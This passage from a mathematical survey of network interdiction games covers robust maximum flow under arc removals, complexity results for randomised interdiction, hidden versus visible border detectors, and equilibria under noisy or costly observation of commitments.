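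$$\max_{x}\;\min_{|S|=k}\;\sum_{P\cap S=\varnothing}x_P .$$

The sum counts only the paths that avoid every removed arc. A company that fears accidents rather than attacks can use the same formula, with S as the worst combination of k failures.

Bertsimas and colleagues compare the two orders on a small network. Ten small pipes run from an oil field to a pumping station, and each can carry 1 unit. Two large pipes run from the station to a port, and each can carry all 10 units. The interdictor can remove one pipe. If it goes first, removing a large pipe achieves nothing, because the other can carry all the oil. It does better to remove a small pipe, which cuts the flow to 9 units.

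If the operator goes first, it sends 5 units through each large pipe. The interdictor removes one of these pipes, so 5 units arrive. The operator can't improve on this, because at least half of whatever it sends has to go through one of the two large pipes. The change of order therefore reduces the delivery from 9 units to 5.

### What happens to interrupted flow

The formula assumes that the operator loses everything on a path when the interdictor removes any of its arcs. This suits sealed trains with fixed routes. But if one pipe out of a pumping station is broken, oil can leave by another, so Bertsimas and colleagues also study a version with rerouting. In this version, the operator can send a new flow after the removal, as long as no arc carries more than it did in the original plan.

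With one removal, the two versions give the same result, because the surviving arcs already carry as much as the rule allows and have no room for the interrupted flow. With two removals, one can free room for the flow that the other interrupts.

Another network from the same paper shows this. Twelve small pipes that can carry 1 unit each and one main that can carry 18 lead to the pumping station. Three very large pipes lead from the station to the port. The interdictor can remove two pipes.

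| Order and rules | Units that arrive |
|---|---|
| Interdictor removes two pipes first, in full view | 11 |
| Operator routes first and can reroute | 10 |
| Operator routes first and can't reroute | 8 |

An interdictor who moves first removes the main and one small pipe. An operator who moves first can send 30 units, 10 through each of the three pipes to the port. In each of those pipes, 4 units come from the small pipes and 6 from the main. If the interdictor then removes two of the pipes to the port, 10 units arrive under either rule.

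Rerouting increases the amount that arrives if the interdictor removes the main and one pipe to the port. Without rerouting, only 8 units arrive, which is the oil from the small pipes that was already heading for the two surviving port pipes. With rerouting, 12 arrive, because each surviving pipe has 6 units of space that oil from the main would have used, and the two together can also take the 4 units that were heading for the removed pipe. The interdictor's best reply therefore leaves 8 units without rerouting and 10 with it, and no other plan guarantees the operator more.

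For a network of this shape with K small pipes, the paper gives the result of a visible removal as K − 1. That is correct for two removals, but the general result for k removals is K − k + 1. The paper also proves that rerouting can multiply the operator's guaranteed delivery by at most k.

*Rerouting flows when links fail* (Matuschke, McCormick and Oriolo, 2017) uses a different repair rule, motivated by communication networks, where operators don't want to disturb traffic that a failure hasn't affected. The operator may reroute only the interrupted flow, starting from the broken link, and all of it must reach the destination. The operator therefore has to leave spare capacity in advance.

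Biefel, Kuchlbauer and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Static and Dynamic Maximum Flows*, describe a stricter "arc model", which requires every junction to be able to pass on its planned outflow even if k of the arcs into it fail. In the example with the main, the operator could then plan to send only 11 units on from the station, and after two failures among the port pipes only 11/3 units would be certain to arrive. The plan must withstand two failures before the station and another two after it, although the interdictor has only two removals in all. But the arc model is easy to solve for any k.

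### Why routing first costs nothing

Bertsimas and colleagues use the name "randomised network interdiction" for the game in which the operator sees only the interdictor's probabilities. They average flows to prove that this game has the same value as one in which the operator routes first and the interdictor sees the flow before acting.

Let f(S, x) be the amount that arrives when the operator plans the flow x and the interdictor removes the set S. Write α for a probability distribution over sets of arcs and β for one over whole flows, and let f(α, β) be the expected amount that arrives. The proof is a chain of four equalities:

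$$\begin{aligned}\min_{\alpha}\max_{x} f(\alpha,x)&=\min_{\alpha}\max_{\beta} f(\alpha,\beta)\\&=\max_{\beta}\min_{\alpha} f(\alpha,\beta)\\&=\max_{\beta}\min_{S} f(S,\beta)\\&=\max_{x}\min_{S} f(S,x).\end{aligned}$$

1. Letting the operator randomise over flows gains it nothing. Instead of tossing a coin between 10 units through one large pipe and 10 through the other, it can send 5 through each.
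2. The minimax theorem allows the exchange of order once both players randomise.
3. The interdictor is now the follower, so it doesn't need to randomise.
4. The operator can again replace its mixture of flows with the average flow. Whatever the interdictor removes, the average flow delivers at least as much as the mixture does on average, so its worst case is at least as good.

Steps 1 and 4 require that the average of two flows be possible and deliver at least the average of the amounts they deliver. It is possible because if both flows respect the capacities, so does their average. Without rerouting, the amount that arrives is a sum over the surviving paths, so the average flow delivers exactly the average amount. With rerouting, half of what survives from each flow fits inside the average flow, sometimes with room for more, so it delivers at least the average amount. The argument fails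 for a single truck, which has to take one route and cannot split its load.

The simultaneous game therefore has the same value, and an operator that can divide its flow gains nothing by hiding its plan, at least on average. The interdictor still benefits from secrecy, because it may need to choose its target at random. In the network with ten small pipes, it can announce that it will toss a coin to decide which of the two large pipes to remove. This limits the expected delivery to 5 units, as seeing the operator's plan would, but only if the operator doesn't learn the result of the toss.

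### How much a visible removal gives away

Bertsimas and colleagues also found that, with k removals, the operator can deliver at most k + 1 times as much against the best fixed, visible interdiction as against the best randomised one. The bound holds with or without rerouting.

They derive it from a linear program, but an argument about cuts is shorter. Suppose N units can still get through after any k visible removals. Let the operator limit the flow on every arc to N/(k + 1). It can still send N units in total, because every cut still has a capacity of at least N:

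- If at least k + 1 arcs in the cut can carry N/(k + 1) each, those arcs alone can carry N.
- If fewer can, the interdictor could remove all of them and N units would still get through the rest of the cut. The limit doesn't affect those remaining arcs, so they can carry N.

An interdictor who sees this flow and removes k arcs destroys at most kN/(k + 1) units, so at least N/(k + 1) units arrive, which gives the bound.

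The first pipe network shows that the bound is the best possible. With K small pipes into the station and k + 1 large ones out of it, a visible removal leaves K − k units. An interdictor who secretly picks k of the large pipes at random leaves an expected K/(k + 1). For K = 10 and k = 1, these are the 9 and 5 found above. For K = 100 and k = 3, they are 97 and 25, and the ratio approaches 4 as K grows with k fixed at 3.

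This network is an extreme case, because a visible removal achieves nothing unless the interdictor settles for the small pipes. In the network with the main, a visible removal leaves 11 units and a randomised one leaves 8 or 10, a difference much smaller than a factor of three.

### One removal

Aneja, Chandrasekaran and Nair solved the robust flow problem for k = 1 in polynomial time in *Maximizing residual flow under an arc destruction* (2001). With one removal, the interdictor destroys exactly the flow on the arc it picks, so it picks the arc carrying the most flow. The operator can therefore cap the flow on every arc at some amount θ, find the largest flow F(θ) within that cap, and choose θ to maximize F(θ) − θ.

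Disser and Matuschke (2017) report in *The Complexity of Computing a Robust Flow* that the resulting flow can also be a maximum flow of the original network. The operator then gives up nothing when no arc fails. But not every maximum flow is robust. Ridremont, Watel and colleagues (2017) point out in *Adaptive Network Flow with k-Arc Destruction* that most standard maximum-flow algorithms would send all ten units through the same large pipe, which leaves nothing if that pipe fails.

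Aneja and colleagues' method also works when the operator can send only whole units, although the guarantee may be lower. With eleven small pipes instead of ten, the best split is 5.5 units through each large pipe. If the units are whole barrels, the operator has to send 6 and 5, and only 5 are safe.

For larger k, the operator can maximize F(θ) − kθ in the same way, but this may be too pessimistic. It subtracts the flow on each removed arc in full, even if the same oil was going to pass through two of them. In the network with the main, the best limit is 6 units per pipe, which guarantees 18 − 12 = 6 units, whereas the best plan guarantees 8. Bertsimas and colleagues prove that the true value is never more than

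$$1+\frac{\lfloor k/2\rfloor\,\lceil k/2\rceil}{k+1}$$

times this guarantee. The brackets mean rounding down and up. For k = 2 the factor is 4/3, which the example reaches exactly. For k = 10 it is about 3.3.

### Two removals and a faulty proof

In 2007, Du and Chandrasekaran published a proof that the problem without rerouting is NP-hard for k = 2. The proof starts from the interdictor's linear program. Write $u_a$ for the capacity of arc a and $z_S$ for the probability that the interdictor removes the set S. The program also gives each arc a price $y_a$ per unit of capacity:

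$$\begin{aligned}\min_{y,z\ge 0}\quad&\sum_a u_a y_a\\ \text{subject to}\quad&\sum_{a\in P}y_a+\sum_{S\cap P\ne\varnothing}z_S\ge 1\ \text{ for every path }P,\\&\sum_S z_S=1.\end{aligned}$$

The second sum in the path constraint is the chance that the interdictor breaks the path, so the prices along a path must add up to at least the path's chance of surviving. The total price of all the capacity is therefore an upper limit on what the operator can expect to deliver. With ten small pipes and two large ones, the interdictor removes each large pipe with probability 1/2, and each small pipe has a price of 1/2. Every path satisfies its constraint because 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, and the total price is 5.

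For k = 2 and 40 arcs, the program has 780 probabilities and 40 prices, which is manageable. But it has one constraint per path, and the row of 21 towns has more than a million paths. The usual workaround is to build up a short list of violated constraints, much as Israeli and Wood's method builds up a list of paths. For k = 1, a shortest-path calculation finds a violated constraint. Du and Chandrasekaran proved that finding one is NP-hard for k = 2, and they concluded that the robust flow problem is NP-hard too.

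Disser and Matuschke found the gap. Grötschel, Lovász and Schrijver proved that if finding violated constraints is hard, then so is optimizing over the same constraints, but their theorem applies only when the objective can be any linear function. The objective here contains the prices y but not the probabilities z, so it could be easy to optimize even though others are hard.

The networks in the 2007 proof were easy cases of the robust flow problem. Each had a cut of two arcs, so an interdictor who could remove two arcs could stop all flow, and the answer was clearly 0 without calculation.

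By then, Bertsimas and colleagues had used the result to argue that the case of two or more random removals is hard. In 2022, Biefel and colleagues still listed the question as open.

Disser and Matuschke proved that the problem is NP-hard if k can grow with the network, even when every arc's capacity is either 1 or unlimited. Their proof uses the fact that, when many arcs can be removed, finding the most damaging set is hard even if the flow is known. With a fixed k, the interdictor can try every set, so the proof doesn't apply.

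They also showed that the problem is easy when every capacity is 1. If the smallest cut has c arcs and c is at least k, the interdictor can reduce the flow to c − k by removing k arcs from that cut. Any maximum flow guarantees the operator at least c − k, because each removal destroys at most 1 unit. In general, though, if the operator can send only whole units, telling whether 2 or 3 of them can survive is NP-hard even for k = 2.

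### Matuschke's proof for every fixed k above 1

The question stayed open until November 2025, when Matuschke proved in *Stronger Hardness for Maximum Robust Flow and Randomized Network Interdiction* that the problem without rerouting is NP-hard for every fixed k above 1. The same result holds for randomised interdiction, which has the same value.

The proof starts from fractional graph colouring, which can be pictured as a timetabling problem. Five committees in a circle must each meet for an hour. Each shares a member with the next, so neighbours can't meet at the same time. If every meeting has to run without a break, the committees need three hours. If meetings can be split, they need only two and a half, with a different pair of non-neighbouring committees meeting in each of five half-hour sessions. For committees with any pattern of clashes, deciding whether the meetings fit into ℓ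 hours, where ℓ is a whole number, is NP-complete even if meetings can be split.

Matuschke turns each clash into one stage of a network. The stages are connected in series, and each consists of ℓ parallel arcs with a capacity of 1. In the stage for a clash between committees v and w, one arc belongs to v, another to w, and the rest to no committee. The operator has to send ℓ units, which fills every arc.

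Suppose for the moment that the interdictor can remove two arcs together only if they belong to the same committee, and that the operator must keep its loss to 1 unit. Each of the two arcs carries 1 unit, so removing both loses 2 units minus the flow that uses both. To keep the loss to 1, all the flow on any one of v's arcs must also use all of v's other arcs.

Each path therefore corresponds to a set of committees and uses all of their arcs. No two of these committees clash, because the path can take only one arc in the stage for each clash. Each path represents a session of the timetable, and the amount of flow on it is the session's length. Each of a committee's arcs carries 1 unit, so every committee meets for one hour in total. The sessions take ℓ hours altogether. The operator can keep its loss to 1 unit exactly when such a timetable exists.

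The real interdictor can remove any two arcs. To discourage it from removing forbidden pairs, Matuschke adds extra traffic that has to pass through both arcs of each such pair. Removing both arcs destroys the shared traffic only once, so it does less damage than removing a permitted pair. The extra traffic has its own starts and destinations. The last part of the proof adds arcs around the network so that a flow from a single start to a single destination has to keep to those starts and destinations.

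Fractional colouring is itself a linear program that is hard to solve. Matuschke starts from it and so avoids the step from violated constraints to optimization that failed in 2007.

Matuschke shows that if k can grow with the network, the problem is probably harder than anything in NP. Israeli and Wood wrote shortest-path interdiction as a mixed-integer program of reasonable size, but no one can do the same for this problem unless widely believed conjectures about complexity are false.

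### Why randomising makes the problem harder

Randomising often makes a game easier to solve, because probabilities can vary smoothly and definite choices can't. Here it does the opposite:

| Version | k = 1 | Fixed k of 2 or more | k grows with the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interdictor removes arcs in full view | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-hard |
| Interdictor randomises, operator can reroute | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-hard |
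| Interdictor randomises, operator can't reroute | Polynomial | NP-hard | NP-hard |

If k is fixed, an interdictor who does not randomize can try every set of k arcs, as in shortest-path interdiction. With 40 arcs and two removals, this takes 780 ordinary maximum-flow calculations.

An interdictor who randomises has infinitely many distributions over those 780 sets to choose from. Testing even one is difficult, because the interdictor has to know how the operator would reply, which depends on each path's chance of surviving. With one removal, the probabilities add up along a path like distances, as in Washburn and Wood's game. With two removals, both may fall on the same path, so the chance of losing it depends on which pairs of arcs it contains, and a shortest-path calculation can't account for pairs.

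This difficulty explains why trying every set no longer works, but it doesn't prove that the problem is hard. The mistake made in 2007 was to treat it as a proof.

Rerouting removes the difficulty for a fixed k because the operator no longer has to specify each unit's path. Ridremont and colleagues write a single linear program with the original flow and one surviving flow for each set of k removed arcs. Each flow is described only by the amount on each arc, so for 40 arcs and two removals the program has 780 surviving flows of at most 40 numbers each.

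The problem without rerouting also becomes easy if the interdictor steals goods instead of removing arcs. In Matuschke's 2016 model, train robbers can take any amount from any train, at a cost per unit that depends on where they attack. They attack each train at its cheapest point and start with the trains that are cheapest to rob. No unit can be stolen twice, so the overlaps disappear, and the operator can find its best plan in polynomial time for any budget. Dahan and colleagues' game, in which the attacker pays for each arc instead of having a fixed number of removals, can also be solved in polynomial time.

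An operator who must plan for two or more removals without rerouting may have to accept an approximate answer. Every known fast method has a guarantee that worsens roughly in proportion to k, as the formula with 4/3 and 3.3 does. Nobody has shown that a better guarantee is impossible, and Matuschke lists this among the main open questions.

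## When only part of a move is seen

Suppose an informer tells the police about some of a smuggler's trips but not others. In the three-route network, let r be the probability that the interdictor sees the operator's path. The operator knows r but not whether the interdictor has seen a particular trip. The detection probability is 1/7 when r is 0 and 1/4 when r is 1, but it reaches 1/4 well before the interdictor sees every trip.

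### A path seen some of the time

When the interdictor sees the path, it inspects that route. When it doesn't, it inspects the route where an inspection is most likely to succeed, given the operator's probabilities. The overall detection probability is therefore

$$r\left(x_A+\tfrac12x_B+\tfrac14x_C\right)+(1-r)\max\left(x_A,\;\tfrac12x_B,\;\tfrac14x_C\right).$$

Always taking C makes the first bracket as small as possible, while spreading the trips over all three routes does the same for the second. As r rises, the operator gives up A and then B:

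| Operator's probabilities on A, B and C | Detection if seen | Detection if not seen | Overall detection | Best when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/7, 2/7, 4/7 | 3/7 | 1/7 | (1 + 2r)/7 | r is at most 1/5 |
| 0, 1/3, 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 | (1 + r)/6 | r is between 1/5 and 1/2 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | r is at least 1/2 |

To see why the operator gives up A at r = 1/5, suppose it moves a small probability 6ε from A, with 2ε going to B and 4ε to C. On trips that the interdictor sees, detections fall by 6ε on A and rise by ε on each of the other two routes, a net fall of 4ε. On the other trips, the interdictor can inspect B or C, where the detection probability has risen by ε. The change helps the operator if 4r > 1 − r, or r > 1/5.

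The same reasoning applies to B. Shifting 4ε from B to C lowers detection by ε on trips that the interdictor sees and raises it by ε on the rest, so the shift helps when r exceeds 1/2.

The interdictor can guarantee these results too. At r = 1/5, it should never inspect A on days without news, because the informer alone makes A dangerous enough. On those days it inspects B with probability 1/4 and C with probability 3/4. The operator then faces a detection probability of 1/5 on every route.

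Once r is above 1/2, more surveillance doesn't help the interdictor. The operator always takes C, and the interdictor expects this and inspects C even on days without a report, so a report that the truck is on C doesn't change where the patrol goes. But the interdictor can't dismiss the informer, because the operator would then go back to using all three routes.

The point at which surveillance stops raising the detection probability depends on the network. In the port example, the smuggler keeps using the mixed strategy for a hidden path until r reaches 4/5, and the detection probability rises steadily from 2/9 to 2/5. With ten parallel routes on which every inspection succeeds, the detection probability is r + (1 − r)/10, which keeps rising until r = 1 because the operator has no safer route to switch to.

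These results also depend on what the operator knows about the surveillance. Suppose the police use an aircraft that flies on half of all days. If the smuggler knows which days the aircraft flies, they can take C on those days and use all three routes on the others, which gives a detection probability of (1/4 + 1/7)/2, or about 0.20. If the smuggler knows only that the aircraft flies half the time, the probability is 1/4, the same as if the aircraft flew every day. The police should therefore keep the flight schedule secret.

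A smuggler who doesn't suspect any surveillance will keep using all three routes, and the detection probability will be (1 + 2r)/7 for every r, up to 3/7. Surveillance above r = 1/2 is useful only against a smuggler who underestimates it.

### Learning a position or a path

An interdictor may also see every trip but learn only part of the route. *Attrition Game Models with Asymmetric Information on a Network* (Hohzaki and Sunaga, 2016) studies the same game of attackers and defenders as Hohzaki and Tanaka, with the attackers as the operator. An arc's exchange rate is the number of attackers that one defender eliminates on it. Partway through the trip, one side learns about the other. The defenders may learn where the attackers are, and possibly which path they will take from there. The attackers may learn how many defenders are still available, or exactly where those defenders will be.

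Their example has five junctions, seven arcs, and 12 members on each side. If neither side learns anything, the defenders put 7.38 of their members on one of the two arcs leaving the start and 4.62 on the other (the model allows fractions). The exchange rates on these arcs are 0.5 and 0.8, so the attackers lose 3.69 members on either arc, and 8.31 survive. Washburn and Wood's method gives the same numbers when exchange rates replace detection probabilities. The two arcs form the minimum cut, with capacities of 2 and 1.25, and dividing the 12 defenders by the total capacity of 3.25 gives 3.69.

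Knowing this deployment doesn't help the attackers, since they lose 3.69 members whichever route they take. Hohzaki and Sunaga prove that in their model the attackers never gain from information about the defenders. The defenders can divide their forces, so they have a best plan that doesn't require randomising. The attackers have to randomise because they travel as one group, so only information about them is valuable.

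How valuable depends on what the defenders learn. Hohzaki and Sunaga varied the exchange rate on one arc into the destination and calculated the number of surviving attackers:

| Exchange rate on the arc | Defenders learn nothing | Defenders learn the position | Defenders learn the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 8.31 | 7.65 | 5.89 |
| 0.7 | 8.31 | 7.12 | 3.60 |
| 1.0 | 8.31 | 6.69 | 3.60 |

At a rate of 0.7, learning the path is worth about four times as much to the defenders as learning the position. They can keep all 12 members in reserve until they know the path, then send them to the arc ahead that is worst for the attackers, where they eliminate 12 × 0.7 = 8.4 attackers. Raising the rate above 0.7 on that arc doesn't help the defenders, because the attackers can avoid it and face a rate of 0.7 elsewhere.

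In these games the attackers know that the defenders will learn something. Hohzaki and Tanaka also considered attackers who don't know, and attackers who know but can't change their path. When the defenders learned only the attackers' position, the average numbers of survivors were:

| Network | Defenders learn nothing | Attackers know and can change path | Attackers know but can't change path | Attackers don't know |
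|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.3 | 7.1 | 5.3 | 3.9 |
| 2 | 9.2 | 8.9 | 8.3 | 6.2 |
| 3 | 9.2 | 9.0 | 8.8 | 6.0 |
| 4 | 10.0 | 9.6 | 9.3 | 6.0 |

When the defenders could see the attackers' position, at most 0.4 fewer attackers survived if the attackers knew they were seen and could respond, but 2.9 to 4.0 fewer survived if they didn't know. The defenders therefore gained much more from the attackers not knowing than from the position itself, so an interdictor who can track a truck has good reason to keep the tracking secret.

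On networks 2 to 4, the attackers avoided most of these losses by planning for discovery at the start. Being able to change path afterwards added only 0.2 to 0.6 survivors, compared with 1.8 on network 1. On network 3, this gain rose from 0.2 to 0.9 when the defenders always learned the attackers' position at one of three particular junctions. More paths ran through each of these junctions, so the defenders could infer less about where the attackers would go next. With only ten games per network, the small differences may be due to chance.

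### Visible, hidden and partly visible detectors

In Nehme's border-crossing problem, the detectors can be all visible, all hidden or some of each. Secrecy matters because a detector can be in only one place.

In what Nehme calls the single-country case, each smuggler passes through exactly one crossing. The interdictor has b detectors and knows only that smuggler s comes with probability $\pi_s$. This smuggler gets through crossing k with probability $u_{sk}$ if it has no detector and $g_{sk}$ if it has one. With equal installation costs, the interdictor's problem is

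$$\min_x\;\sum_s \pi_s\,\max_k\big[u_{sk}(1-x_k)+g_{sk}x_k\big]\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad\sum_k x_k=b .$$

When the smugglers can see the detectors, $x_k$ is 1 if crossing k has a detector and 0 if it doesn't. When they can't, $x_k$ is the probability that crossing k has a detector, so it can be any number from 0 to 1. The formula is otherwise the same, so hiding the detectors turns a problem whose variables must be 0 or 1 into a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time.

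Suppose there is one smuggler and n identical crossings, the detectors never miss, and the smuggler always gets through a crossing without one. If b is less than n and the detectors are visible, the smuggler finds an open crossing and escapes with probability 1. If they are hidden, the interdictor places them at random and the smuggler escapes with probability

$$1-\frac{b}{n}.$$

If 20 of 100 crossings have detectors, hiding the detectors reduces the probability of escape from 100% to 80%. Each additional hidden detector lowers it by one percentage point, whereas additional visible detectors have no effect until every crossing has one.

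#### Why visible detectors are hard to place

Visible detectors are easy to place if the interdictor knows which smuggler is coming. The interdictor installs them at crossings in the smuggler's order of preference until the budget runs out. If it skipped a crossing, the smuggler would use that one, and detectors at less-preferred crossings would have no effect.

With several possible smugglers, the problem is NP-complete even if every detector costs the same, because the smugglers have different preferences. Suppose three smugglers are equally likely. One can use crossings 1 and 2, another 2 and 3, and the third 1 and 3. Two visible detectors that never miss can stop only one smuggler, so the probability of escape is 2/3. Hiding the same detectors makes it possible to cover each crossing with probability 2/3, which lowers the probability of escape to 1/3.

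With more crossings and smugglers, the visible version of this example contains the clique problem, which is to decide whether a group includes b people who all know one another. Each crossing corresponds to a person, and each smuggler to a pair of people who know each other. The interdictor can cover b crossings and stops a smuggler only by covering both of that smuggler's crossings, so it needs the b people with the most pairs who know each other. If it could always find them, it could also solve the clique problem by checking whether every pair among them know each other.

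The problem is still easy to solve for some budgets. If the interdictor could buy any number of detectors at a fixed price each, it could find the best plan in polynomial time, and that plan would also be optimal for the number of detectors it uses. Nehme shows that the plans for different prices are nested, so moving to a larger plan never requires removing a detector. However, this method doesn't find the best plans for budgets that fall between these. In the example with three smugglers, it gives the best plans for zero and three detectors but not for one or two.

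NP-completeness also doesn't rule out fast solutions in practice. Nehme merges smugglers who rank the crossings in the same order, tightens the constraints, and uses a search designed for this problem. In one test with 90 detectors, a standard formulation was still unsolved after two hours, while Nehme's method took 2.6 seconds.

#### Combining visible and hidden detectors

In the partly visible version, the interdictor first places some detectors in full view, then places others secretly while the smuggler chooses a crossing. A crossing can have a visible detector, a hidden one, both or neither.

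Suppose again that detectors never miss, and that the interdictor has four visible detectors and three hidden ones for ten identical crossings. The smuggler avoids the visible detectors, so the interdictor should place the hidden ones at random among the other six crossings. This catches the smuggler with probability 3/6. The hidden detectors alone would catch the smuggler with probability 3/10, so the visible ones help by reducing the number of crossings the smuggler can choose from. Hiding all seven would raise the probability to 7/10.

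Visible detectors may still be worth buying if they cost less. Suppose a hidden detector costs three units and a visible one costs one. With nine units, the interdictor should buy three hidden detectors, which catch the smuggler with probability 3/10. With one more unit, it should instead buy ten visible detectors and close all ten crossings.

Nehme's model for the general problem gives each crossing an on-off variable $t_k$ for the visible detector and a probability $x_k$ for the hidden one. Let $g_{sk}$ now be smuggler s's chance of getting through with only a hidden detector at the crossing, $v_{sk}$ with only a visible one, and $w_{sk}$ with both. The smuggler's overall chance of escape, $\theta_s$, must satisfy

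$$\begin{aligned}\theta_s&\ge u_{sk}(1-x_k)+g_{sk}x_k-M t_k,\\ \theta_s&\ge v_{sk}(1-x_k)+w_{sk}x_k\end{aligned}$$

for every crossing. The number M is large enough to switch off the upper constraint when the crossing has a visible detector. The interdictor minimizes the average of $\theta_s$ over the possible smugglers. If the hidden detectors all cost the same, this is a single mixed-integer program in which only the visible detectors need on-off variables. It can't be easier in general than the fully visible problem, which is the special case with no hidden detectors.

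Nehme also studies more abstract games in which a player makes some choices openly before a simultaneous game begins. One such game can be set in a museum whose corridors meet at corners. During the day, a guard sets up posts at k corners, where a thief can see them. At night, the guard secretly chooses one post to sit at, and the thief chooses one corridor to use. The guard catches the thief if he is sitting at either end of that corridor.

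If every corridor has a post at one end or both, the guard can pick a post at random and catch the thief with probability at least 1/k. If some corridor has no post, the thief uses it and always escapes. Deciding whether a probability of 1/k is possible therefore means deciding whether k corners can cover every corridor. This is the vertex cover problem, which is NP-complete. Nehme uses it to prove that the general problem of openly adding to one's own strategies is strongly NP-complete, meaning that it stays hard even when the numbers involved are small. The problem of openly removing an opponent's strategies, as a visible detector does when it closes a crossing, is also strongly NP-complete.

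### When the observation may be wrong

The informer in the three-route network either named the correct route or said nothing. Suppose instead that the informer always names a route but is wrong with probability ε. An interdictor who follows every report catches the operator with probability at least (1 − ε)/4, and an operator who always takes C is caught with probability at most 1/4. A small error rate therefore changes the value of the game only slightly. If the informer is wrong 1% of the time, the value is between 0.2475 and 0.25.

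A small error in what the follower observes can matter much more outside zero-sum games, where a leader may benefit from having its move seen. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, argued that even slight noise eliminates this advantage.

Bagwell's example fits two firms choosing how much to produce. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, gives the payoffs, with the leader's first in each pair:

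| | Follower produces a small amount | Follower produces a large amount |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader produces a large amount** | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| **Leader produces a small amount** | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

If the follower can't see the leader's choice, the leader does better producing a small amount, whatever the follower does. The follower therefore produces a large amount, and both get 4. If the follower can see the choice, the leader produces a large amount, the follower's best reply is to produce a small one, and the leader gets 5.

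Suppose the follower receives a report that is wrong 1% of the time. If the follower is certain that the leader has chosen a large amount, it will dismiss any report to the contrary as an error and produce a small amount. But then the leader can switch to a small amount and get 6, so always choosing the large amount is not part of any equilibrium. The only equilibrium in pure strategies is the one from the simultaneous game, in which the leader gets 4. The same argument applies to any nonzero chance of error, however small.

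Van Damme and Hurkens (1997) replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* that this conclusion depends on ignoring mixed strategies. They showed that when the noise is small, Bagwell's game always has a mixed equilibrium close to the result with perfect observation.

With a 1% error, the leader in this equilibrium chooses the large amount 99% of the time. A report of a small amount is then as likely to be wrong as right, because each case has probability 0.99 × 0.01. The follower can no longer dismiss the report and is willing to respond to it about half the time, which is just enough to keep the leader from switching to the small amount more often. The leader's average payoff is 4.99, almost the full 5.

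Turocy calculated that this equilibrium exists as long as the report is right at least three-quarters of the time. At a 1% error, there is another mixed equilibrium, in which the leader chooses the large amount only 1% of the time and gets about 4.01. Van Damme and Hurkens therefore proposed a theory of equilibrium selection that picks the equilibrium favouring the leader.

Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, studied games with several leaders and followers. They found that, except in games with special coincidences among the payoffs, at least one subgame perfect outcome of the game without noise is still approximately an equilibrium outcome when players observe earlier moves with a small amount of noise. An outcome is subgame perfect if every player would reply sensibly to any earlier move.

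*The Fragility of Commitment* instead assumes that the follower has to pay a small cost to see the leader's choice. In many standard games, including the usual model of firms competing over quantities, the payoffs are then the same as if the follower couldn't see it at all. A follower who is sure of the leader's choice won't pay to check it, so the leader is free to change it.

Mixed strategies can also avoid this problem. In Bagwell's example, suppose looking costs 0.01. The leader can choose the large amount 99% of the time, while the follower looks half the time and otherwise assumes the leader has chosen the large amount. Neither gains by deviating, and the leader gets 5. In *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, Pelosse (2024) finds a mixed equilibrium that fully preserves the value of commitment in contests where the follower can pay for a more precise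 signal.

Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested the two predictions with students playing a similar game for money. Each version had 20 leaders and 20 followers, who played five rounds and never met the same opponent twice. The number of leaders who chose the action that pays off under perfect observation was:

| Chance of a wrong report | First round | Last round |
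|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15 | 14 |
| 1% | 13 | 19 |
| 10% | 7 | 14 |

With a 10% error, the leaders' choices in the first round resembled Bagwell's prediction, but they moved away from it as the leaders gained experience. With a 1% error, their choices ended up almost exactly at van Damme and Hurkens's equilibrium. With a 10% error, about 18 of the 20 leaders would choose the action in that equilibrium, but fewer did so even after five rounds. Huck and Müller think that some leaders in the version without errors switched because they were bored.

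## When one player's gain is not the other's loss

Announcing a mixed strategy neither helps nor hurts a player in a zero-sum game, because one player's gain is the other's loss. The game is no longer zero-sum when the operator pays for transport and the interdictor pays for attacks, since the money one player spends does not go to the other. A player can then gain by announcing its probabilities first.

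### Transport costs and attack costs

Dahan and Amin's 2015 flow game includes both kinds of cost. The operator chooses a flow x, and the interdictor simultaneously chooses a set μ of arcs to attack. Write F(x) for the amount the operator sends and F(x^μ) for the amount that arrives. The payoffs are

$$u_1=p_1F(x^{\mu})-C_1(x),\qquad u_2=p_2\big[F(x)-F(x^{\mu})\big]-C_2(\mu).$$

Each unit that arrives is worth p₁ to the operator, and each unit lost is worth p₂ to the interdictor. The operator pays the transport cost C₁ on everything it sends, including units that are lost. The cost C₂ of attacking a set of arcs equals the total capacity of those arcs.

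Let α be the cost of moving one unit along the cheapest path, and let Θ be the maximum flow. Dahan and Amin assume that some maximum flow uses only paths that cost α. The equilibrium then depends on how p₁ compares with α and how p₂ compares with 1:

| Values | Operator | Interdictor | Operator's payoff | Interdictor's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p₁ < α | Sends nothing | Doesn't attack | 0 | 0 |
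| p₁ > α, p₂ < 1 | Sends the maximum flow | Doesn't attack | (p₁ − α)Θ | 0 |
| p₁ > α, p₂ > 1 | Randomises | Randomises | 0 | 0 |

In the first case, transport costs more than the goods are worth. In the second, an attack costs more than the value of the flow it could stop. Only in the third case can both sending goods and attacking be worthwhile, and there no pair of definite choices is stable. If the operator always sends goods, the interdictor attacks, so the operator stops sending, the interdictor stops attacking, and the operator starts sending again.

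In one equilibrium of the third case, the operator sends the whole maximum flow with probability 1/p₂ and otherwise sends nothing. The interdictor attacks every arc of a minimum cut with probability 1 − α/p₁ and otherwise does nothing. Other equilibria exist, but Dahan and Amin prove that they all have the same payoffs and the same expected flows and costs.

Their example network has three routes that can carry one unit each at a transport cost of 3, so the maximum flow is 3 and attacking the minimum cut costs 3. Suppose that each unit is worth 6 to the operator if it arrives and 2 to the interdictor if it doesn't. The payoffs, with the operator's first, are:

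| | Interdictor doesn't attack | Interdictor attacks the cut |
|---|---|---|
| **Operator sends 3 units** | 9, 0 | −9, 3 |
| **Operator sends nothing** | 0, 0 | 0, −3 |

In equilibrium, the operator sends flow and the interdictor attacks, each with probability 1/2. On average, 1.5 units set out and 0.75 arrive. The deliveries are worth 4.5 to the operator, the same as it spends on transport, and the 0.75 units lost are worth 1.5 to the interdictor, the same as it spends on attacks.

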